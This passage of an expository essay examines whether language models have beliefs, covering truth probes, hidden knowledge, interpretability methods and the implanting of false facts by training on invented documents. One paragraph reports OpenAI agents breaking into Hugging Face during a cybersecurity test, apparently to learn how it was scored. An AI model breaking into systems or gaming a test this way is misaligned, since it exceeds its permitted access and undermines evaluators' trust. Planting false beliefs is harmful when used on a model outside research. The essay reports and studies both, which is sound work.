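Newell's definition does not require such contact at the moment of answering. Under this definition, a chatbot knows the fact about Burundi if ascribing that knowledge to it lets Clara predict its answers, routes and travel advice. Shanahan acknowledges that his disagreement with Newell is partly verbal. When he asks whether a system "really" knows something, he is asking whether we would still want to use the word "know" after learning how the system works.

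The psychologist Ilker Yildirim and the philosopher L.A. Paul take a middle position in *From task structures to world models* (2023). They grant that language models have *instrumental* knowledge, the ability to perform a wide range of tasks well. To predict the next word accurately, a model has to infer the task from the text, such as translating or summarizing, and continue accordingly. People also have *worldly* knowledge, based on mental models that share the structure of what they represent, such as the way solid objects push on one another. A translation program might do its job well with very little worldly knowledge.

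Yildirim and Paul asked GPT-4 whether it is easier to balance a ball on a box or a box on a ball. It correctly chose the ball on the box in all ten attempts. When they asked about a sphere and a cube instead, it said in eight of ten attempts that balancing the cube on the sphere was easier. Someone who pictures the objects would be unlikely to change their answer because the names changed. The result suggests that GPT-4's answers depended on how often certain phrases occur together. But GPT-4 may also have had a usable model of the objects that it didn't use when the wording was less common. We can't tell which explanation is right from ten attempts at each of two questions, and GPT-4 is now an old model.

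Yildirim and Paul's distinction is more useful than a flat denial because it allows degrees. They expect language models to acquire partial worldly knowledge in most realistic settings, since a rough model of the world is enough for many tasks and a detailed one takes a lot of computation to run. They admit that it takes "a leap of faith" to suppose that models trained on ordinary text recover the full causal structure behind it. Their requirement also differs from Shanahan's, because a model could contain an accurate map of Africa with no means of checking it, and a system with a very crude map could still look up every border.

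### Agents that can check their answers

Shanahan did not rule out that a system built on a language model could have beliefs. He thought it would be more natural to ascribe them to a larger system that consulted reliable sources and corrected itself, or one that acted in the world through a robot. In 2022 he discussed a robot system called SayCan, in which a language model suggested simple actions, such as finding a sponge, and a separate component used the robot's sensors to estimate which actions were possible. He found SayCan's use of language too limited to justify much talk of understanding.

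Tool-using agents now meet more of his conditions. Such an agent is a language model connected to software that carries out the model's commands and adds the results to its text. Suppose the mail-order shop asks an agent to change the cost of postage. The agent opens a file called "prices", finds no postage there, searches the other files and edits the right one. We can explain the search by ascribing to the agent a belief that postage was in "prices", which it gave up when it read the file. Unlike a bare model, the agent can test its expectation against the file and act differently if the expectation is wrong.

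The change is limited because the agent's weights usually stay the same, so tomorrow it may look in "prices" again unless it has kept a note. The belief, if we call it one, belongs to the model together with its text, files and tools. Shanahan's broader reason for caution still applies, since these systems did not learn language by living among other speakers in a shared world. But his claim that the bare model has nothing to check its words against is no longer a reason to deny that the whole system has beliefs, at least about things its tools can reach.

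Tools also give an observer more evidence about goals, because an agent can go to considerable trouble to do something nobody asked for, whereas a chatbot can only answer Clara. During a cybersecurity test, OpenAI agents broke into the AI platform Hugging Face. In its *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, judged that the agents mainly wanted to understand how the test was scored, not to steal its answers. Either goal could explain the break-in, so the judgement also depends on assuming that the agents acted for the reasons they wrote down.

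## Looking for beliefs inside a language model

A language model's written explanation of how it reached an answer can be wrong. A developer who has the model's weights can look for better evidence by recording its activations while it works. But she first needs to know what distinguishes a belief from a state that merely carries information.

Suppose the processor in the mail-order shop's computer runs hotter when many orders come in. An engineer with a thermometer could tell whether the shop was busy. But no line of the program responds to the temperature, so it would be odd to say that the program believes the shop is busy.

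The philosopher David Chalmers (2025), in *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence*, finds two ideas in many theories of what an inner state represents. The first is information, where a state represents cats if it reliably occurs when cats are around. The second is use, where a state represents cats if it leads to behaviour directed at cats, such as talking about them. The processor's temperature carries information about orders, but the program doesn't use it. Chalmers notes that philosophers increasingly combine the two ideas, because information works poorly for abstract subjects such as democracy, and use often leaves several interpretations open.

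### Training a truth probe

Researchers train a truth probe to tell from a model's activations whether the sentence it has just processed is true. Herrmann and Levinstein (2024), in *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs*, compare this to using a brain scan to find out whether a person believes a claim. A typical procedure has four steps:

1. Collect sentences whose truth or falsity nobody disputes, such as "Paris is the capital of France" and "Penguins can fly".
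2. Run each sentence through the model and copy the activations from one layer, often those for the last word.
3. Adjust the probe's own weights until it separates the true sentences from the false ones. The model's weights stay the same, and the probe never receives the sentences themselves.
4. Test the probe on new sentences, preferably about other subjects.

A real model has thousands of activations at each layer. Suppose there were only two, x₁ and x₂, and that training gave the probe the formula

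z = 2x₁ − x₂ − 3.

The probe turns z into a probability that the sentence is true, 1/(1 + e⁻ᶻ). If "Burundi is south of Rwanda" produces the activations (3, 1), then z is 2 and the probability is 0.88. If "Tanzania is south of Rwanda" produces (1, 2), then z is −3 and the probability is 0.05.

Amos Azaria and Tom Mitchell trained truth probes in 2023 and reported high accuracy, but their sentences contained no negations. When Herrmann and Levinstein added sentences such as "Paris is not the capital of France", accuracy on a set of common facts fell from over 80% to between 40% and 60%, roughly chance. Some training on other negated sentences did not solve the problem. The probes had apparently learned to detect a feature that correlates with truth only in simple positive sentences. For example, they might have detected that a sentence's words often occur together, which adding "not" hardly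 changes.

Even a probe that handled every sentence correctly would show only that the activations contain the information. To find out whether the model uses it, researchers have to change the activations. Chalmers describes an experiment in which Kenneth Li and colleagues trained a network to play the board game Othello and found that probes could read the pieces' positions from its activations. When the researchers changed the activations for a black piece on one square to those for a white piece, the network made moves that suited the altered board. The experiment found both a structure that carries the information and a process that uses it.

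### Four standards for a belief

Herrmann and Levinstein propose four standards for deciding whether a state inside a model is like a belief. A state can meet each of them to a greater or lesser degree.

- *Accuracy*: on questions where the model ought to have true beliefs, most of what the probe reads should be true.
- *Coherence*: the readings should be logically consistent, cover combinations such as "A and B", and stay the same if somebody rewords a sentence.
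- *Uniformity*: one way of reading the activations should work for different subjects, such as cities and numbers.
- *Use*: the model should use the state as a belief when it works out what to write.

Herrmann and Levinstein require accuracy even though beliefs can be false. They compare looking for beliefs in a language model to interpreting a speaker of an unknown language. An interpreter starts with what the speaker says about the rain or the chairs in the room, where mistakes are unlikely, and can identify false beliefs later. Herrmann and Levinstein also think true beliefs should help explain why language models perform so well.

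Accuracy and coherence alone cannot identify a belief, because other properties can pass the same tests. A probe might detect what most Westerners believe, which matches the truth on any list of undisputed facts. Or it might detect what would be true in an imaginary world where Paris is in Spain. Its readings would then be coherent, but some would be false.

To illustrate use, Herrmann and Levinstein imagine asking a model whether to take an umbrella, a newspaper or an apple out into the rain. The model recommends the umbrella. They then imagine shifting its activations for "umbrellas help keep people dry" towards falsity. If the model now recommends the newspaper, that is some evidence that those activations were working as a belief about umbrellas.

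By these standards, Azaria and Mitchell's probes do well on accuracy for the kind of sentence Azaria and Mitchell used. They fail on coherence, because anyone who believes that Paris is the capital of France should reject "Paris is not the capital of France." This is also a bad sign for uniformity, since a method that fails when one word is added may not work on a new subject. Because Azaria and Mitchell selected their probes by accuracy alone, their results are not evidence of use.

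In 2023, Samuel Marks and Max Tegmark tried to improve on earlier work by looking for a representation of truth that stayed coherent across logical combinations of sentences. To test whether a model used this representation, they altered its activations while it judged whether a statement was true. But the direction in the activations that separated true from false differed even between positive and negative statements about cities. Herrmann and Levinstein count this as weak evidence against a uniform representation of truth.

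Uniformity is the least convincing of the four as a requirement for belief. Herrmann and Levinstein call it pragmatic, because it ensures that people can find and read the state. They allow that a model that tracked truth differently for each subject would still have beliefs in some sense. So when a probe works on one subject and fails on another, the reason may be a limit of the probe rather than a lack of beliefs in the model.

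Use raises a different difficulty because nobody can predict what a model will do with a belief without knowing its goals. A model needs to know Rwanda's neighbours whether it wants to inform Clara about them or deceive her. The ambiguity that affected her questions to the chatbot therefore also affects experiments on its activations.

### Logging what a system thinks

Chalmers wants researchers to look for propositional attitudes as well as truth. A *propositional attitude* is a state such as believing, wanting or supposing that something is so. Clara can believe that it will rain, want it to rain, or merely suppose that it will rain while she plans her journey. The proposition is the same in each case, but she will act differently depending on her attitude to it.

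Chalmers thinks that understanding an AI system requires knowing both the propositions it represents and its attitudes toward them. If researchers find the concepts "kill" and "humans" active in a system, it could be representing either "kill humans" or "don't kill humans". If they find that it represents an earthquake happening, they still need to know whether it expects the earthquake or has it as a goal.

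He proposes *thought logging* as a challenge. A thought logger would take the facts about a system's computation, and perhaps some about its surroundings, and list the system's attitudes as they change. In his example, a chess program's log records the goal of winning, a judgement with probability 0.8 that a certain queen move will win, the goal of making that move, and then the move.

A complete log may be impossible, because logical closure could give a system infinitely many beliefs. Chalmers suggests logging only active judgements or the most important attitudes. He reviews four methods that might contribute to a log:

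| Method | What it provides | Where it falls short |
|---|---|---|
| Causal tracing | The activations that matter most to an answer such as "Paris" | Handles one fact at a time, depends on wording, and does not yet cover goals or probabilities |
| Probing | A chosen proposition, read from the activations | Somebody must choose the proposition and know when it is true; no obvious way to extend it to goals |
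| Sparse autoencoders | Active concepts, without anybody listing them beforehand | Provides concepts more readily than whole propositions |
| Chain of thought | Whole statements, sometimes with goals and probabilities | Often inaccurate or incomplete, and suits only systems that reason this way |

Meng and colleagues used causal tracing, which disrupts and restores a model's activations, to study facts about the Eiffel Tower. Chalmers points out that causal tracing relies almost entirely on use, while probing relies mainly on information. A model edited to place the tower in Rome may complete "The Eiffel Tower is in" with "Rome" but still not name the Eiffel Tower when asked about a tower in Rome.

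A sparse autoencoder is a second network that describes a model's activations using very many units, nearly all of which are zero at any moment. In 2024 Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, built one with 34 million units, about 100 of which were active at a time. One unit responded to the Golden Gate Bridge, and when researchers amplified it, Claude talked about the bridge obsessively. Another was active when the model was sycophantic. As Chalmers notes, a person can flatter somebody without having the concept of flattery, so that unit may register what the model is doing rather than something the model represents.

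Researchers have made some progress from detecting concepts to detecting propositions. In 2024 Jiahai Feng and colleagues used one probe to find the names in a short text, another to find the countries, and a third to find which name went with which country. They could then read "Greg lives in Italy" from the model's activations. The method works only for the kinds of proposition that the researchers have prepared for, so it is far from a general log of propositions.

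### Facts that models encode but do not state

Gekhman, Ben David and colleagues (2025), in *Inside-Out*, asked whether language models contain more facts than they express. They defined a model's knowledge of a fact by how well some method of scoring answers ranks the right ones above the wrong ones. For one question,

K = pairs in which the right answer scores higher ÷ all pairs of a right and a wrong answer.

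They calculated K with two kinds of score. External scores use only the probabilities the model gives to words, while internal scores can use the model's activations. If an internal score ranks answers better than every external score, the model has *hidden knowledge*.

One question was which company produced the Volvo B58. It is a bus, made by Volvo Buses, but B58 is also the name of a BMW engine. Gemma 2 9B, a small model from Google, gave these results:

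| Answer | Right? | Probability of writing it | Probe's score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Volvo Buses | yes | about 0 | 0.465 |
| Volvo | yes | 0.012 | 0.080 |
| BMW Group | no | 0.001 | 0.065 |
| BMW engines | no | about 0 | 0.028 |
| BMW | no | 0.761 | 0.024 |
| Stellantis | no | about 0 | 0.002 |

Two right answers and four wrong ones make eight pairs of one right and one wrong answer. Ranking answers by the probability of writing them puts the right answer higher in three of the pairs, so K is 3/8. The probe ranks the right answer higher in all eight, so K is 1.

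Gekhman and colleagues tested three small models, including Llama and Gemma, on about 1,700 questions about spouses, manufacturers, record labels and authors. For each question, they sampled 1,000 answers from the model and added the correct one if it was missing. They trained a linear probe on separate questions, mostly ones the model could already answer. The probe's average K was higher than that of the best external method for every model and every kind of question. The relative difference averaged 40%, ranging from 14% for Llama to 57% for Gemma.

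In 9% of the questions, the probe ranked the correct answer above every wrong one, although the model had not produced it once in 1,000 attempts. Gekhman and colleagues say that the model knows such an answer perfectly. This is too strong, because their measure only compares answers, and an answer can rank first without being likely to be right. The probe gave "Volvo Buses" the highest score, but that score was 0.465, so if we read it as a probability, the answer was more likely wrong than right.

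The result fits Newell's distinction between knowledge and access, since the activations contain information that the model does not use when it answers in its usual way. But Newell also held that if a program succeeds only after somebody rearranges its processes, that person has probably added some knowledge. The trained probe adds knowledge in this way because, although it was not trained on the facts in the test, it learned from labelled examples how to recognize right answers, and the model may have no process that does this as well.

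The evidence therefore concerns a structure below the knowledge level. It doesn't show that any process uses the structure, because nobody changed the activations to see what would happen. The external scores are weak evidence of such a process, since asking a model whether a proposed answer was true always ranked answers better than using its probability of writing them. The models could therefore use some of the information to check an answer even when they did not use it to produce one.

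All three models were small, with 7 to 9 billion weights, so the gap may be larger or smaller in today's leading models. Gekhman and colleagues also did not test whether the models knew related facts, such as whether a model that ranked "Volvo Buses" first knew that the B58 was a bus.

### Implanting a false fact

Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *Believe It or Not*, checked how far a fact spreads through a model's behaviour. They implanted 24 false facts, one at a time, in Llama 3.3 70B. Some were plausible, like a recent political event that never happened, and others were absurd, like gravity weakening with the cube of distance instead of the square. Another was that people usually bake cakes at 450 degrees Fahrenheit, when the usual temperature is 350.

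They compared three methods. Prompting states the false fact in instructions before the conversation, and they used the most effective of 20 versions. Mechanistic editing makes small calculated changes to the weights, as in the Eiffel Tower experiments. *Synthetic document finetuning* trains the model further on invented articles, textbooks and other documents that present the false fact as true. They mixed 40,000 of these documents with 40,000 ordinary web pages.

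To test generality, the researchers gave the model tasks that depended only indirectly on the false fact, such as writing code for a smart oven, describing safety rules for a commercial bakery, or estimating a bakery's maintenance budget. Another language model judged whether each response fitted the false fact or the true one, and the researchers excluded unclear cases. Prompting and document training both changed the responses as expected for most facts, but mechanistic editing did poorly.

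They then challenged the model by telling it that it had just been trained on something false and should answer from first principles, asking it to find errors in a passage containing the false fact, and having another model argue with it for four turns. Prompted models often gave up the claim, while models trained on documents mostly kept it and sometimes tried to persuade the other model, though they kept absurd facts less often. In a separate test on six facts, a reasoning model trained on documents was about as likely to keep the false fact after long reasoning as after none.

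In the last tests, Slocum and colleagues looked for an internal signature of belief. They trained truth probes on 200 true and false statements of general knowledge, then applied them to the implanted facts. After either prompting or document training, the probes usually classified the false fact as true and the fact it replaced as false, except when the false fact was among the most absurd.

Slocum and colleagues got a different result with a stricter probe. They implanted 20 false and 20 true facts in a smaller model, and also used 20 true facts that they had not implanted. For each of these 60 subjects, they trained the probe on the other 59 to separate true from false, then tested it on that one. The probe recognized most of the implanted falsehoods as false. But after document training, it missed all those about events too recent for the model's original training, and three of the five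 about earlier events.

Slocum and colleagues warn that a detectable difference doesn't necessarily mean the model disbelieves a claim. Their invented documents contained more words expressing surprise than ordinary web pages, and the probe may have detected a trace of that. The opposite mistake is also possible. The ordinary probe classified the prompted models' implanted facts as true, yet these models often dropped the facts when challenged. A truth probe may therefore give the same reading for a claim that a model believes and one that it is only going along with.

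These experiments resemble Pylyshyn's test of whether behaviour changes sensibly with a belief, although Slocum and colleagues, who cite Dennett among their philosophical sources, do not make the comparison. The model wrote different code for the oven and different safety rules for the bakery, which would make sense if the usual baking temperature really were 450 degrees. But Pylyshyn assumed that people have beliefs and wanted to know which processes depend on them. Slocum and colleagues wanted to know whether they had given the model a belief at all, and assumed that its answers and code would depend on what it believed.

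In Pylyshyn's terms, training on documents is more like learning a fact than taking a drug, because its effects depend on what the documents say. But the documents came from a detailed story that included consequences of the false fact, so the model may have learned some of those consequences directly instead of inferring them.

Resistance to challenge also calls for caution, because by Pylyshyn's standard a belief should change when there is good reason to change it. A person who has heard one unsupported claim about baking should give it up when someone points out its contradictions, as the prompted models often did. If a model keeps a claim through four turns of good argument, the claim is probably firmly fixed, but it may not respond sensibly to evidence.

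The tests of generality and resistance concern the knowledge level, because they examine what the model does with a fact, regardless of how it stores that fact. The probes provide evidence of a structure beneath that level. Document training must have changed some process that affects behaviour, but Slocum and colleagues did not alter the state that the probes read, so they did not show that it caused the behaviour.

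### Concepts a model is ready to name

On 6 July 2026, Anthropic published an experiment that does alter such states, with a summary called *A global workspace in language models*. The full study, *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Gurnee and colleagues, 2026), looked inside several Claude models for concepts that the models were ready to put into words, whether or not they did.

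Their method, the Jacobian lens, measures how activations affect later words. Suppose that raising one activation by 0.01 raises the model's score for the word "spider" by 0.02 in one text and by 0.04 in another. The effect per unit is 2 in the first text and 4 in the second, or 3 on average. The lens makes this calculation for every activation in a layer, averaged over 1,000 texts. This gives each word a list of numbers v₁, v₂ and so on. When the model is processing a new text with activations h₁, h₂ and so on, the word's score is roughly

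v₁h₁ + v₂h₂ + …

The highest-scoring words name the concepts the model is most ready to mention. Because of the averaging, they include more than the words it is about to write.

For example, Gurnee and colleagues had Claude Sonnet 4.5 complete "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is". In the middle layers, the lens showed "spider", a word that appeared in neither the question nor the answer. They then swapped the amounts of "spider" and "ant" in the activations, changing nothing else, and the model's answer changed from 8 to 6.

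Gurnee and colleagues repeated this with 50 questions that each required an unstated step, choosing each replacement at random from the same category. The answer changed to match the replacement in 70% of cases for Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5, and in 54% for the smaller Haiku 4.5. The "spider" activations might have contained some of the answer "8", so they also swapped the answers themselves. Swapping the unstated steps worked best at earlier layers, as we would expect if the model first identifies the animal and then recalls how many legs it has.

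They also tested whether different processes use the same state. Replacing "France" with "China" changed the model's answers about the country's capital, language and continent. In 192 trials with countries, months, animals and numbers, the swap produced the expected answer 76 times, or 101 times at double strength. It worked badly for numbers. But if the swap from "France" to "China" had only made "Beijing" more likely, we wouldn't expect it to produce the right language and continent as well.

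Another experiment shows that reading a fact out of a model is not enough to show that the model uses it in a given task. The researchers gave the model passages in Spanish, and the lens showed "Spanish" in each of four tasks. When they replaced it with "French", the model said the passage was in French, and when asked for a famous author in that language, it named Victor Hugo instead of Gabriel García Márquez. But it still continued the passage in fluent Spanish, and it could still detect a French sentence inserted in the text.

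The study provides good evidence of both a structure and processes that use it. It describes the model at something close to the symbol level, because it identifies a state that stands for a spider and shows how that state contributes to an answer. It is weaker evidence of beliefs, because the lens finds single words such as "spider", while a belief involves a whole proposition, such as that spiders spin webs. The lens also misses many concepts that take more than one of the model's units of text to write.

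The lens also doesn't show the model's attitude to a concept. When Gurnee and colleagues told Sonnet 4.5 to concentrate on citrus fruits while copying a sentence about a painting, "orange" appeared in the lens. In similar tests, concepts sometimes appeared even when they told the model to ignore them. A concept can therefore be active because the model is inferring something from it, imagining it or trying to ignore it, and in the last two cases the model need not believe anything about it.

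The title refers to a theory of consciousness in which a small part of what the brain processes becomes available to many of its systems at once. Gurnee and colleagues take no position on whether models have experiences. Anthropic's *External commentary on Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* introduces the outside experts the company invited to comment. Two of them, the neuroscientists Stanislas Dehaene and Lionel Naccache, had helped develop the theory. In *Does Claude possess a conscious global workspace?*, Dehaene and Naccache (2026) say that they exchanged several rounds of questions with one of the researchers, and that the study changed partly in response. This scrutiny is useful, but it isn't an independent replication. Outsiders can try the lens on models with public weights, but they cannot repeat the swaps on Claude without Anthropic's help.

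### When "belief" does not quite fit

One of Slocum and colleagues' models used a false law of gravity to solve physics problems, but called the law false when asked to find errors in a passage. It is hard to say whether the model believed the law. The question may have no answer, because people developed the notion of belief to describe one another, and it may not suit a language model.

Chalmers replies that people sometimes lack definite beliefs too. The philosopher Eric Schwitzgebel calls such cases "in-between believing". Clara may say that the 8:10 is never late and still leave home early in case it is. But a person's beliefs usually carry over from one day to the next, whereas a model ordinarily starts every conversation in the same state. Herrmann and Levinstein leave open whether a belief must be stable over time.

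Chalmers also suggests that researchers can design new notions for AI systems. A "generalized" attitude would play a similar part to an ordinary one in explaining behaviour but would not require a mind or consciousness. This avoids a dispute about minds. But even a thermostat would have generalized attitudes, so being able to ascribe them to a system doesn't show that doing so is useful.

Explanations in terms of beliefs and goals are more likely to be useful for a language model, because it can apply one fact to many tasks. Chalmers argues, much as Pylyshyn did about people, that a purely computational explanation may predict what a system does but miss generalizations and fail to give its reasons. He also expects any system with beliefs and goals to follow, at least roughly, a principle much like Newell's principle of rationality. This limits how freely researchers can use new notions of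 belief and goal. If they label one state a belief and another a goal, and the two together don't help predict what the system does, at least one label is wrong.

Herrmann and Levinstein accept that researchers may find no state in language models that meets their standards for belief. They think that saying the models have beliefs would then be much less helpful. They seem right about a single verdict of "believes" or "doesn't believe", but a developer can often describe a model without giving one. For example, she can report that it uses the false law of gravity in calculations but rejects the law when asked to check a text. Her users then know what to expect in both situations, whereas "it believes the law" would mislead them about the text check.
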